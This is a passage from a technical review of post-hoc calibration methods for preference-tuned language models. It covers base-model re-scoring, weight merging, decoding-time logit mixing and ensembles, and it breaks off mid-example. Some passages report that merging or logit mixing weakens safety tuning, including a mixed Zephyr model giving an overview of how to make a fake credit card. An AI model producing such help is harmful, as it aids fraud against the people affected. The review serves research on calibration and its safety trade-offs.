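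The method works better with larger models. For the Qwen2.5 family on TriviaQA, BaseCal-ReEval's error fell from 0.112 at 7 billion parameters to 0.044 at 72 billion. Tan and colleagues attribute such improvements to the better calibration of larger base models.

Tan and colleagues also argue that the success of a linear map shows that tuning does not entirely destroy calibration information. This brings their method closer to the first view, that the information is still inside the tuned model. BaseCal-Proj uses only the tuned model's hidden states when it scores an answer, and the base model serves as a teacher during training. However, a low ECE does not prove that the map has recovered the base model's probabilities. When Tan and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small neural network, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.050, less than half the ECE from using the base model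 itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same change raised the ECE from 0.039 to 0.153.

### Limits of the base model as a reference

Developers often do not release base models, especially for systems they offer only through an API. SupportCal needs the tuned model's own base version, and BaseCal needs at least the base model's output layer and the tuned model's hidden states. DACA can use a base model from another family, but it still needs the tuned model's probability for each option.

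The base model's probabilities also depend on wording. A tuned model might answer "That would be Canberra" when the base model's most likely answer is just "Canberra". The base model would then give "That" a low probability, even if it gave almost no probability to any other city. This matters little when the answer is a multiple-choice letter. BaseCal's prompts also reduce the problem by including five examples of brief answers. An assistant's usual paragraph-length replies have no fixed form, and Tan and colleagues did not test long answers.

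A harder problem is that the base model's confidence doesn't reflect any facts or skills that tuning adds, for example in a medical specialty. The tuned model may give a correct answer to which the base model assigns a probability of 20%, and re-scoring would flag that answer as doubtful. DACA avoids matching probabilities on such questions, but it still applies the temperature it learns from other questions to them. When the two models disagree, none of these methods can determine without labels whether tuning corrected a mistake or introduced one.

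The approach also depends on the base model being well calibrated for the task. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when reasoning step by step through mathematics problems. If a tuned model reasons at length before it answers, taking confidence from its base model could replace overconfidence with underconfidence. Tan and colleagues did not test complex reasoning, and the multiple-choice experiments with DACA used the probability of an option letter with no reasoning before it.

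## Mixing the weights of the base and tuned models

DACA and BaseCal use the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence and leave its answers alone. A stronger version of the same view holds that tuning moved the whole model too far, so the repair should move the model itself part of the way back. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Linear interpolation builds a new model by mixing each weight of the two checkpoints:

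$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

The merge coefficient $\lambda$ is the tuned model's share of the mix, so 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the tuned model. At $\lambda = 0.4$, a weight of 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the tuned model becomes 0.54. The merged model is the same size as the two original models and takes no more compute to run than either. Merging requires no training and no GPU. Unlike DACA and BaseCal, it can also change the model's answers.

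Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between them, then

$$\theta(\lambda) = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

SLERP follows an arc, which prevents the weights from shrinking in the middle. Halfway between two vectors of length 1 at a right angle, linear interpolation gives a vector of length 0.71, while SLERP keeps the length at 1. At an angle of 10 degrees, linear interpolation gives a length of 0.996, so the two methods give almost the same result.

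### Why the points in between still work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs badly. The two may compute the same function but have their internal units in a different order. If one has units with weights of 2 and −2 and the other has −2 and 2, both averages are 0. A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its units largely keep their order and roles. Researchers call two checkpoints linearly mode connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights.

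Hu and colleagues use this property to explain why merging restores calibration. They argue that tuning moves the model into a narrow valley of the loss, where its predictions are very confident, and that interpolation moves it back towards the base model's broad basin. They also compare a merge to an average over many plausible models, which is less certain than any one of them. They did not measure the shape of the loss, and they acknowledge having no formal theory of why some merges are more accurate than both of the models they combine.

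### From image models to preference tuning

Researchers mixed the weights of image models before anyone used the technique to repair calibration after preference tuning. WiSE-FT, the best-known form, mixes the weights of a pretrained image model with those of its fine-tuned version to improve accuracy on a new task while keeping the original's ability to handle unfamiliar images. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) applied it to two versions of a model that interprets diffraction patterns. One was better at ranking the right answer first, the other at including it in the top five, and the mixture kept much of both strengths.

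Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used weight averaging to recover abilities that a language model loses in preference tuning. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then applied RLHF. As the reward rose, the model's translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened. They compared averaging with other remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added weights. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly all of them.

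The earlier work mixed the weights of the instruction-tuned model and the RLHF model, so the mixture undid only the last stage of training. Hu and colleagues describe it as starting from the pretrained model, which is where their own mixture starts. They also point out that the earlier work did not study calibration.

Lin and colleagues offer one reason why a mixture might outperform both of the models it combines. In their simplified theory, each model relies on a somewhat different set of features, any of which can fail, and the averaged model can use more of them. They found that averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and performance on language tasks, and then developed a version with a separate mixing ratio for each block of layers.

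### Accuracy and calibration between the two checkpoints

Hu and colleagues merged the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B at steps of 0.1 in $\lambda$. They measured accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. They also measured accuracy on the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset and on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as "write at least 400 words". The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B merged with SLERP, from the base model to the tuned one. The last column is a safety score based on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, where higher is safer.

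| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | MATH (%) | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.311 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.395 | 52.9 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

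At $\lambda = 0.4$ the merge is 4.4 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the tuned model and has less than half its calibration error. Hu and colleagues call such a point a "sweet spot" because it improves on the tuned model in both respects. The base model is still better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.024. If the merge is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is about 66%, which is lower than the tuned model's 93% but still 22 points above the merge's accuracy.

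Accuracy is the surprising part of the result. At $\lambda = 0.4$, a straight line between the two endpoints would give an ECE of 0.228, close to the measured 0.219, but an accuracy of 41.3%, 3 points below the measured value. Moving back towards the base model therefore reduces overconfidence roughly in proportion, while accuracy on this test rises above that of both the base and tuned models.

The same merge also improved calibration on the other two tests with ECE results, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On GPQA, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.3% and lowered the ECE from 0.597 to 0.224. On BIG-Bench Hard, it lowered the ECE from 0.325 to 0.112 but reduced accuracy by 2.2 points.

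The choice of merging formula makes little difference. At $\lambda = 0.4$ on MMLU-Pro, linear interpolation gives an accuracy of 44.2% and an ECE of 0.221, almost the same as SLERP. DARE-TIES, a more elaborate method that randomly drops some of the changes made in tuning and enlarges the rest, gives 43.8% and 0.232. *MI-Distillation* (2026), which mixes a reasoning model with an instruct model to produce training data, also found no consistent advantage in a more elaborate method. In its tests, TIES-merging gave better reasoning scores when the instruct model had a higher weight and worse ones when it had a lower weight.

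Llama-3.1-8B recovers more of its calibration with less mixing. At $\lambda = 0.9$, its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard is 51.0%, slightly above the tuned model's 50.7%, and its ECE falls from 0.198 to 0.074. At $\lambda = 0.7$, its accuracy on GPQA is 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one, and its ECE falls from 0.320 to 0.065.

Hu and colleagues report that merging helps larger models more. For Gemma-3 on MMLU-Pro, the best merge beats the tuned model by less than 1 point at 4 billion parameters, 4.4 points at 12 billion and 4.1 points at 27 billion. The trend is less clear for Qwen2.5, where the gains are 1.3 points at 1.5 billion, 5.1 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 7 billion. Each gain is for the best of nine merges, chosen by its score on the test itself, so it is slightly larger than a user should expect.

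They also find that the best $\lambda$ for larger Gemma models settles at around 0.4 to 0.5, and they recommend 0.5 as a default. Qwen2.5-7B is most accurate on MMLU-Pro at 0.7, but its accuracy is only 0.3 points lower at 0.5. The default lowers Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by more, 1.5 points, because its best value is 0.9.

Extrapolating past the tuned model ($\lambda > 1$) worsens both calibration and task performance. For Gemma-3-12B at $\lambda = 2$, MMLU-Pro accuracy falls to 11.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the ECE rises to 0.672. The model solves 0.6% of the MATH problems and follows 10% of the IFEval instructions.

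### Losses in instruction-following and safety

Mixing the weights improves calibration but undoes some of what tuning was meant to achieve. At its sweet spot of $\lambda = 0.4$, the mixed Gemma-3-12B follows 40.7% of the IFEval instructions, compared with 77.1% for the tuned model, and scores 17 points lower on MATH. At $\lambda = 0.9$ it keeps nearly all of both abilities, but its ECE is still 0.430.

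Moving the weights slightly back toward the base model harms some tuned models much more than others. The next table compares each tuned model with its SLERP merge at $\lambda = 0.9$.

| Model | ECE on MMLU-Pro, tuned | ECE on MMLU-Pro, merged | IFEval, tuned (%) | IFEval, merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 70.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.53 | 0.43 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.48 | 0.34 | 80.6 | 77.6 |
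| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 41.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.47 | 0.27 | 58.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.28 | 71.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.06 | 73.0 | 39.2 |

Mixing removes two thirds of Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error, but also almost half of its ability to follow instructions. The Gemma models keep most of both. The same $\lambda$ evidently undoes much more of the tuning in some model families than in others, so a value that works for one family may not suit another. Gemma-3-27B has the best trade-off. At $\lambda = 0.8$, its IFEval score falls by 5 points, its MMLU-Pro accuracy rises by 2.8 points and its calibration error falls by about a third.

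Some of the IFEval scores look unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B, linear interpolation and SLERP give almost identical results on all the other tests, but at $\lambda = 0.6$ their IFEval scores are 32.7% and 53.4%, respectively. The linear interpolation score also jumps up and down as $\lambda$ rises. The SLERP scores form a smoother curve and are probably more reliable.

Safety declines sooner than instruction-following. Replacing a tenth of Gemma-3-12B's tuned weights with base weights lowers its ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2, about two thirds of the way to the base model's 43.2. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same change lowers the score from 82.8 to 58.1, which is below the base model's 60.3. A merged model can therefore still follow instructions well after losing most of its protection against producing toxic text.

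Hu and colleagues' measurements do not support their claim that no merged model is less safe than the base model, from which they conclude that merging adds no new risk where the base model is already public. All nine merges of Qwen2.5-7B score between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where a lower score is safer, all nine merges of Gemma-3-12B score between 57.2 and 58.8, compared with 56.2 for the base model. The differences are at most 2.6 points and may partly be due to chance.

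Another problem with the argument is that a merged model could do more harm than an equally toxic base model because it is more capable. At $\lambda = 0.4$, Gemma-3-12B has the base model's ToxiGen score but follows instructions twice as often. Anyone replacing a tuned assistant with a merged model should in any case compare it with that assistant, which is much safer than both the merged and base models. Hu and colleagues themselves urge thorough safety testing before deploying a merged model.

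Weight mixing is thus easiest to justify for a narrow task, such as choosing among fixed options, where users do not give the model open-ended instructions. It risks more harm in a general assistant, for which BaseCal has the advantage of leaving the answers unchanged.

### Mixing outputs during generation

Another way to move a model part of the way back is to run both models and mix their outputs at each token. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive such a mixture from the objective of RLHF, which rewards good answers and penalises distance from a reference model. If $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible tuned model satisfies

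$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

Strengthening the penalty from $\eta$ to $\eta/\lambda$, with $\lambda$ below 1, multiplies the reward term by $\lambda$. The resulting model is a mixture of the two that already exist:

$$\pi_{\eta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_\eta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

For a single token, this amounts to averaging the logits:

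$$p = \text{Softmax}\big(\lambda z_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A mixture with $\lambda = 0.4$ therefore approximates a model trained with a penalty 2.5 times as strong. The result is exact for probabilities of whole answers but only approximate when applied token by token. The reference model is usually the model after SFT, but Liu and colleagues note that a pretrained model can also be used.

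The formula also shows how mixing relates to temperature. If tuning had multiplied every base logit by 2.5, a mixture with $\lambda = 0.4$ would multiply them by 1.6, which is the same as applying a temperature of 1.56 to the tuned model. The methods differ when tuning has changed the order of the options, because mixing can change which option ranks first and temperature can't. If the base model gives option A 60% and the tuned model gives option B 95%, the mixture gives B 72% at $\lambda = 0.4$ but gives A 52% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

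To check the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained summarisation models with different penalties and compared them with the corresponding mixtures. The trained models and the mixtures generally produced summaries of similar quality, as judged by another language model, even for some values of $\lambda$ above 1. The researchers did not measure calibration.

Logit mixing can weaken safety in the same way as weight mixing. Liu and colleagues asked versions of a Zephyr-7b chat model how to make a fake credit card. The SFT model listed the steps, while the tuned model advised strongly against it. With $\lambda = 1/6$, the mixture refused to condone crime but gave a general overview of how to make a fake card.

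Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Mixing the weights avoids this, but in a test on Zephyr-7b, Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse than mixing the logits. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training a single model to imitate the logit mixture, which removes the extra time and memory during generation but requires retraining.

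### Merging compared with a fitted temperature

Hu and colleagues prefer merging to temperature scaling because a temperature cannot improve accuracy, needs labelled examples for each task, and does not improve open-ended text. They did not compare the two methods directly. The first reason is sound wherever merging raises accuracy. The second is weaker, because finding the best $\lambda$ also takes labels. The default $\lambda$ of 0.5 needs none, but it leaves Gemma-3-12B with an ECE of 0.265 on MMLU-Pro, and DACA can set a temperature without labels too.

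*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured comparison for a different kind of training, in which Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models are trained on their own solutions to mathematics problems. One method, STaR, uses only the correct solutions. The paper's own method, EpiCaR, also trains the model to say whether each solution is correct. The paper measures confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model judges its answer.

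They then merged each trained model with the model it was trained from, choosing $\lambda$ based on both accuracy and calibration. Separately, they fitted a temperature on 500 held-out questions. The table shows the ECE on MATH for the models trained with EpiCaR.

| Model | Uncorrected | Merged | Temperature | Merged, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.871 | 0.848 | 0.532 | 0.514 |
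| Llama-3-3B | 0.108 | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.415 | 0.443 | 0.362 | 0.361 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.297 | 0.161 | 0.079 | 0.018 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.137 | 0.176 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.131 | 0.123 | 0.088 | 0.103 |

Temperature scaling alone gives a lower calibration error than merging alone for all six EpiCaR models and all six STaR models. If $\lambda$ were chosen only for the lowest ECE, merging would do better only for Qwen-3-4B, where the best merges give the starting model a weight of four fifths. Merging raised the accuracy of the EpiCaR models by at most 0.7 points, a small gain given its higher calibration error.

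Combining a merge with a temperature beat a temperature alone for four of the six EpiCaR models, but by a wide margin only for Qwen-3-1.7B. For the STaR models, adding a merge lowered the error in two cases, raised it in two and made no difference in two.

These experiments put merging at a disadvantage because the starting models were often no better calibrated than the trained ones. Llama-3-8B began with an ECE of 0.496, so moving the EpiCaR model back towards it increased the error. A base model is usually much better calibrated than its preference-tuned version, so merging can recover more calibration in that setting. Even so, the best merge of Gemma-3-12B is overconfident by 22 points on MMLU-Pro. Fitting a temperature to the merged model could reduce this error while keeping the gain in accuracy, but Hu and colleagues did not try it.

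## Averaging over prompts, adapters and models

Weight mixing turns two checkpoints into one model, whereas an ensemble keeps its members separate, runs each on the same question, and averages their output probabilities. Advocates of ensembles hold the third view of where the lost information lies. A tuned model may give 98% to an answer that changes when the question is worded slightly differently. A single output distribution doesn't reveal this instability, but comparing outputs under varied conditions does.

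Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself (for example, when several answers are acceptable), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that repeated sampling from one prompt mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, and that changing the prompt adds information about epistemic uncertainty.

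### Why disagreement lowers confidence

Suppose three members answer a question with four options:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Member 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Member 3 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The members have an average confidence of 85% in their own answers, but the ensemble has only 60% confidence in A, because member 2 puts most of its probability on B. For $M$ members, the confidence of the average can never exceed the average confidence:

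$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

The two sides are equal only if every member ranks the same option first. Averaging therefore reduces confidence on questions where members choose different answers and leaves it unchanged on the rest. If member 2 had also given A 85%, the ensemble's confidence would be 85% whether or not A was correct, so averaging cannot reveal an error that all members share.

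The formula also doesn't adjust the reduction in confidence to match accuracy. If every member were already calibrated, averaging would lower confidence while usually keeping or raising accuracy, so the ensemble would be underconfident. Averaging suits overconfident models, but it may correct them too little or too much.

### Reordering the options

The cheapest way to get several members out of one model is to change the prompt. CAPE, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2023, averages predictions over different orders of the options or different wordings of the prompt. With $K$ options, a simple version moves the last option to the front $K$ times, so that every answer appears once in every position. If $x_r$ is the prompt with the options in order $r$, the averaged probability of answer $a$ is

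$$\bar{p}(a) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{r=1}^{K} p(\text{letter of } a \text{ in order } r \mid x_r)$$

A model that cannot tell four options apart might give 91% to whichever comes first and 3% to each of the others. Averaged over four orders, each with a different answer first, every answer gets 25%, which is the right confidence for a guess. If the model instead gives one particular answer 91% wherever it appears, that answer's average stays at 91%.

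Luo, Lin and colleagues tested this version of CAPE alongside SupportCal, their method for fitting a temperature to the base model. Neither method uses labels. CAPE lowered the average ECE from 0.319 to 0.180 for twelve tuned models on MedMCQA, and from 0.264 to 0.075 for seven on MathQA. The table shows the six models they tested on both datasets.

| Model | MedMCQA, uncorrected | MedMCQA, CAPE | MedMCQA, SupportCal | MathQA, uncorrected | MathQA, CAPE | MathQA, SupportCal |
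|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.380 | 0.213 | 0.045 | 0.370 | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.028 | 0.292 | 0.018 | 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.060 | 0.277 | 0.109 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.273 | 0.172 | 0.050 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.034 | 0.156 | 0.021 | 0.074 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.337 | 0.212 | 0.023 | 0.373 | 0.149 | 0.113 |

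For Llama-3-8B on MathQA, CAPE's error was 0.018, well below SupportCal's 0.061 and DACA's 0.066. CAPE also beat both methods on MathQA for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MedMCQA, it beat both for only one of the twelve models, Yi-1.5-34B.

Before correction, the six models in the table have an average error of about 0.29 on both MathQA and MedMCQA. CAPE removes 71% of it on MathQA and 38% on MedMCQA, so the difference must come from the tasks. Luo, Lin and colleagues do not explain this, but a plausible reason is that more of the error on MedMCQA is shared across option orders, so averaging cannot remove it. A math word problem requires calculation, and a model that has to name a letter immediately may rely on superficial cues such as an option's position, so reordering the options changes its answer. A wrong answer to a medical question is more likely to reflect a false association,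 say between a drug and a disease, which reordering doesn't change. Counting how often each model's answers change when the options are reordered would test this explanation.

CAPE needs one run per option for every question, whereas a model with a fitted temperature needs one run per question. CAPE also needs the option probabilities. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024), which reproduced CAPE with ten random orders, points out that a user who lacks these probabilities has to estimate them by sampling each order many times. Ten orders with 30 samples each would take 300 runs per question.

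### Rewording the question

Open questions have no options to reorder, but a user can reword them. In an example from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 was asked whether the rapper Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is younger. It wrongly answered "No" with 92% probability. Asking again in the same words would mostly have repeated the mistake. Four paraphrases produced two answers of "Yes" and two of "No", each with a probability between 83% and 97%.

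SPUQ scores the original answer $y_0$ by how well it agrees with the answers $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ to the changed prompts:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

For yes-or-no questions, $s$ is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. For longer answers, it is the similarity between the texts. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the changed prompt and the original, so a poor paraphrase counts for less. With equal weights, the confidence in the Jay-Z example is 2/4, or 0.50. Besides paraphrasing, SPUQ can add meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, replace the general instruction that precedes the question, or change the sampling temperature.

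Gao and colleagues also tried averaging the model's confidence in each of its answers. In the example this gives 92% again, because it averages confidence in "Yes" with confidence in "No". Neither way of combining the answers was best in every test, but only the first measures disagreement among them.

Across five GPT and PaLM models, SPUQ halved the ECE on average compared with the other methods tested. On a summarisation task, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.406 with ordinary repeated sampling and 0.209 with SPUQ. Improvement levelled off at about five changed prompts, or six runs per question. Gao and colleagues chose the type of change and the scoring method on 30 labelled examples, so SPUQ still needed some labelled data. Raising the sampling temperature also lowered the ECE, so some of the gain may come from the same softening as a fitted temperature provides. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

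### Adding misleading text

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds text that pushes the model towards another answer, rather than paraphrasing the question. This distractor can be an assertion (such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by a different option), a question that suggests that option, or a misleading sentence in the material the model has to judge. CaliDist normally uses one distractor for each option the model did not choose. In tests on four models, accuracy was often above 80% for answers that rarely changed and dropped sharply for less stable ones.

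If the model has confidence $p$ in its original answer $\hat{y}$, and confidence $p_j$ in its answer $\tilde{y}_j$ to the prompt with distractor $j$, CaliDist computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{\tilde{y}_j \ne \hat{y}\}\, p_j, \qquad \delta = \left| p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \right|, \qquad r = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is high when the model confidently switches answers, $\delta$ is the change in average confidence, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A logistic curve, fitted on 200 labelled examples, turns the reliability score $r$ into a factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the original confidence by this factor gives the corrected confidence without changing the answer.

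Jawad and Caragea intend a high $\mu$ to bring the score down to zero regardless of $\delta$, but a small enough $\delta$ cancels that effect. Suppose a model answers a three-option question with a confidence of 0.95. If one distractor makes it switch with a confidence of 0.80 and the other leaves its answer in place at 0.90, then $\mu$ is 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.10 and $r$ is 6. If both distractors make it switch with a confidence of 0.94, then $\mu$ is 0.94 and $\delta$ is 0.01, so $r$ is again 6.

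The table gives average ECE with assertions as distractors. The averages cover seven classification tests for the two open models and three for the two closed ones.

| Model | Uncorrected | Agreement of 15 samples | One temperature | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.206 | 0.199 | – | 0.036 |
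| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 | 0.175 | – | 0.043 |

CaliDist has the lowest error in every row, but the comparison favours it because it uses 200 labels to set the scale of its confidence, while the agreement scores use none. The temperature for Qwen3-8B also seems badly fitted. On a test of whether two tweets are paraphrases, temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 0.395 to 0.388. Qwen3-8B was almost always certain on this test and right about 60% of the time, so a much higher temperature should have removed most of the error.

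Giving every answer on that test a confidence of 60% would have lowered the Brier score from 0.397 to about 0.240. CaliDist lowered it to 0.219, so most of its improvement could have come from reducing all confidences equally. CaliDist also raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64, which temperature scaling cannot do on a two-option test because it keeps the confidences in the same order. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same test, it is unclear whether CaliDist did better than vector scaling fitted on the same number of labels. Vector scaling had an ECE of 0.037, while the paper reports 0.070 for CaliDist in one table and 0.025 in another.

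CaliDist can also start from the confidence a model states in words. With this kind of confidence, the gains on the two closed models were small and depended on the distractor. Misleading sentences inside the material lowered the average error from 0.119 to 0.109 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.127 to 0.123 for Gemini, while the other two kinds of distractor raised it slightly. With either kind of confidence, CaliDist takes one extra run for each option the model did not choose, or nine on a test with ten categories.

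### Training several adapters

Ensemble members can differ more if each one has its own trained weights. Training and storing several copies of a large model usually takes too much compute and storage, so researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices, giving $W + BA$. An adapter of this kind takes up 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for LLaMA-13B.

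Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five adapters for LLaMA-13B on the same multiple-choice questions, varying the adapters' random starting values and the order of the questions. Averaging the adapters' probabilities takes five runs per question but only one copy of the large model in memory. The same procedure would leave a preference-tuned model's own weights fixed, but it needs labelled questions and further training, so it is a borderline case of post-hoc repair. LLaMA-13B is a base model, so the overconfidence in this experiment came from training on the task, not from preference tuning.

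The ensemble was usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, but its calibration error still varied widely between datasets. ECE was 0.06 on CommonsenseQA, which had 8,741 training questions, and 0.40 on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, which had 411. Accuracy on those subjects was 41%, so the average confidence must have been about 81% if the ensemble was overconfident throughout. Adapters trained from the same base model on the same 411 questions probably make many of the same errors. Wang and colleagues also found that averaging could stop helping when they ended training early or strongly penalised departures from the base model's predictions, both of which keep the adapters similar.

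Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, derive many members from a single trained adapter. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, treats the trained weights $\hat{\theta}$ as the most plausible of many possible values and describes the others with a normal distribution:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat{\theta}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

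The matrix $F$ measures how strongly the predictions on the training data depend on the weights, and $\gamma$ sets how far the weights may vary when the data does not constrain them. Weights with little effect on the training predictions therefore get a large variance. With six million adapter weights, the full matrix would have 36 trillion entries, so Laplace-LoRA stores a compressed version for each layer.

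For a new question, the method uses the derivatives $J$ of the logits with respect to the adapter weights to translate uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the logits:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat{z},\, J \Sigma J^T)$$

It then draws sets of logits from this distribution, applies the softmax to each, and averages the probabilities. Suppose there are two options and the trained adapter gives one a logit 4 higher than the other, which is a confidence of 98%. Draws with differences of 0, 4 and 8 have the same mean but give confidences of 50%, 98% and almost 100%, which average 83%. A question unlike the training data tends to produce widely spread draws, so averaging lowers the confidence more.

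Laplace-LoRA needs one ordinary run per question plus the derivatives for each option. It needs no separate calibration set, because the training data also determines $\gamma$. Yang and colleagues report considerably better calibration for Llama-2-7B on six commonsense reasoning tasks.

More recent tests raise doubts about whether adapter methods are worth the extra computation. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared several of them on Qwen3 models, using ten samples per prediction for methods that require sampling. On OpenBookQA, a common test in earlier work, a single adapter with a fitted temperature was competitive with two recent Bayesian methods. On Winogrande, another common test, the differences between methods shrank as the training set grew.

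Samplawski and colleagues argue that an adapter has little to learn on many of the usual tests. On ARC-Challenge, for example, training one raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They say that on such tests these methods become a very expensive way to calibrate a model on familiar data. Training an adapter can also make a model more overconfident. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3% but raised the negative log-likelihood from 1.75 to 4.76. Anyone who already has a good tuned model has little reason to train adapters just to average them.

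### Combining models from different families

Models from different developers differ in their training data and tuning, so they probably share fewer errors than five adapters on one model do. They also divide text into different tokens, which makes it impractical to average their probabilities token by token. For multiple-choice questions, the user can average the models' probabilities for each option, using weights that add up to 1. For free text, the user can group the answers by meaning and add up the weights of the models that gave the answers in each group.

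One overconfident model can dominate a simple average. Suppose one model gives A 99% and B 1%, while two others each give A 30% and B 50%. The ensemble's top answer is A, with a confidence of 53%, although two of the three models rank B higher. If a temperature first lowers the overconfident model's probabilities to 55% for A and 25% for B, the ensemble's top answer becomes B, with 42%. Calibrating each model before averaging therefore weights their predictions more fairly. The average may then be underconfident and need its own correction.

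Running three models of similar size on every question takes about three times the computation of running one. SupportCal avoids this by using other base models only while fitting the temperature.

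## Measuring agreement between repeated answers

The simplest form of the third view needs only one prompt and one model, whereas an ensemble needs several prompts, adapters or models. The user asks the same question several times with random sampling and counts how many of the answers agree. This method needs only the text of the replies, so it works through any API, and it suits free-form answers, which have no fixed options. However, each sample requires a full generation.

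### From ten samples to a confidence

Suppose a user asks a model ten times who wrote *Frankenstein* and gets these replies:

| Reply | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 3 | 1 |
| It was Mary Shelley. | 2 | 1 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley wrote it. | 1 | 1 |
| Bram Stoker | 3 | 2 |
| Percy Shelley | 1 | 3 |

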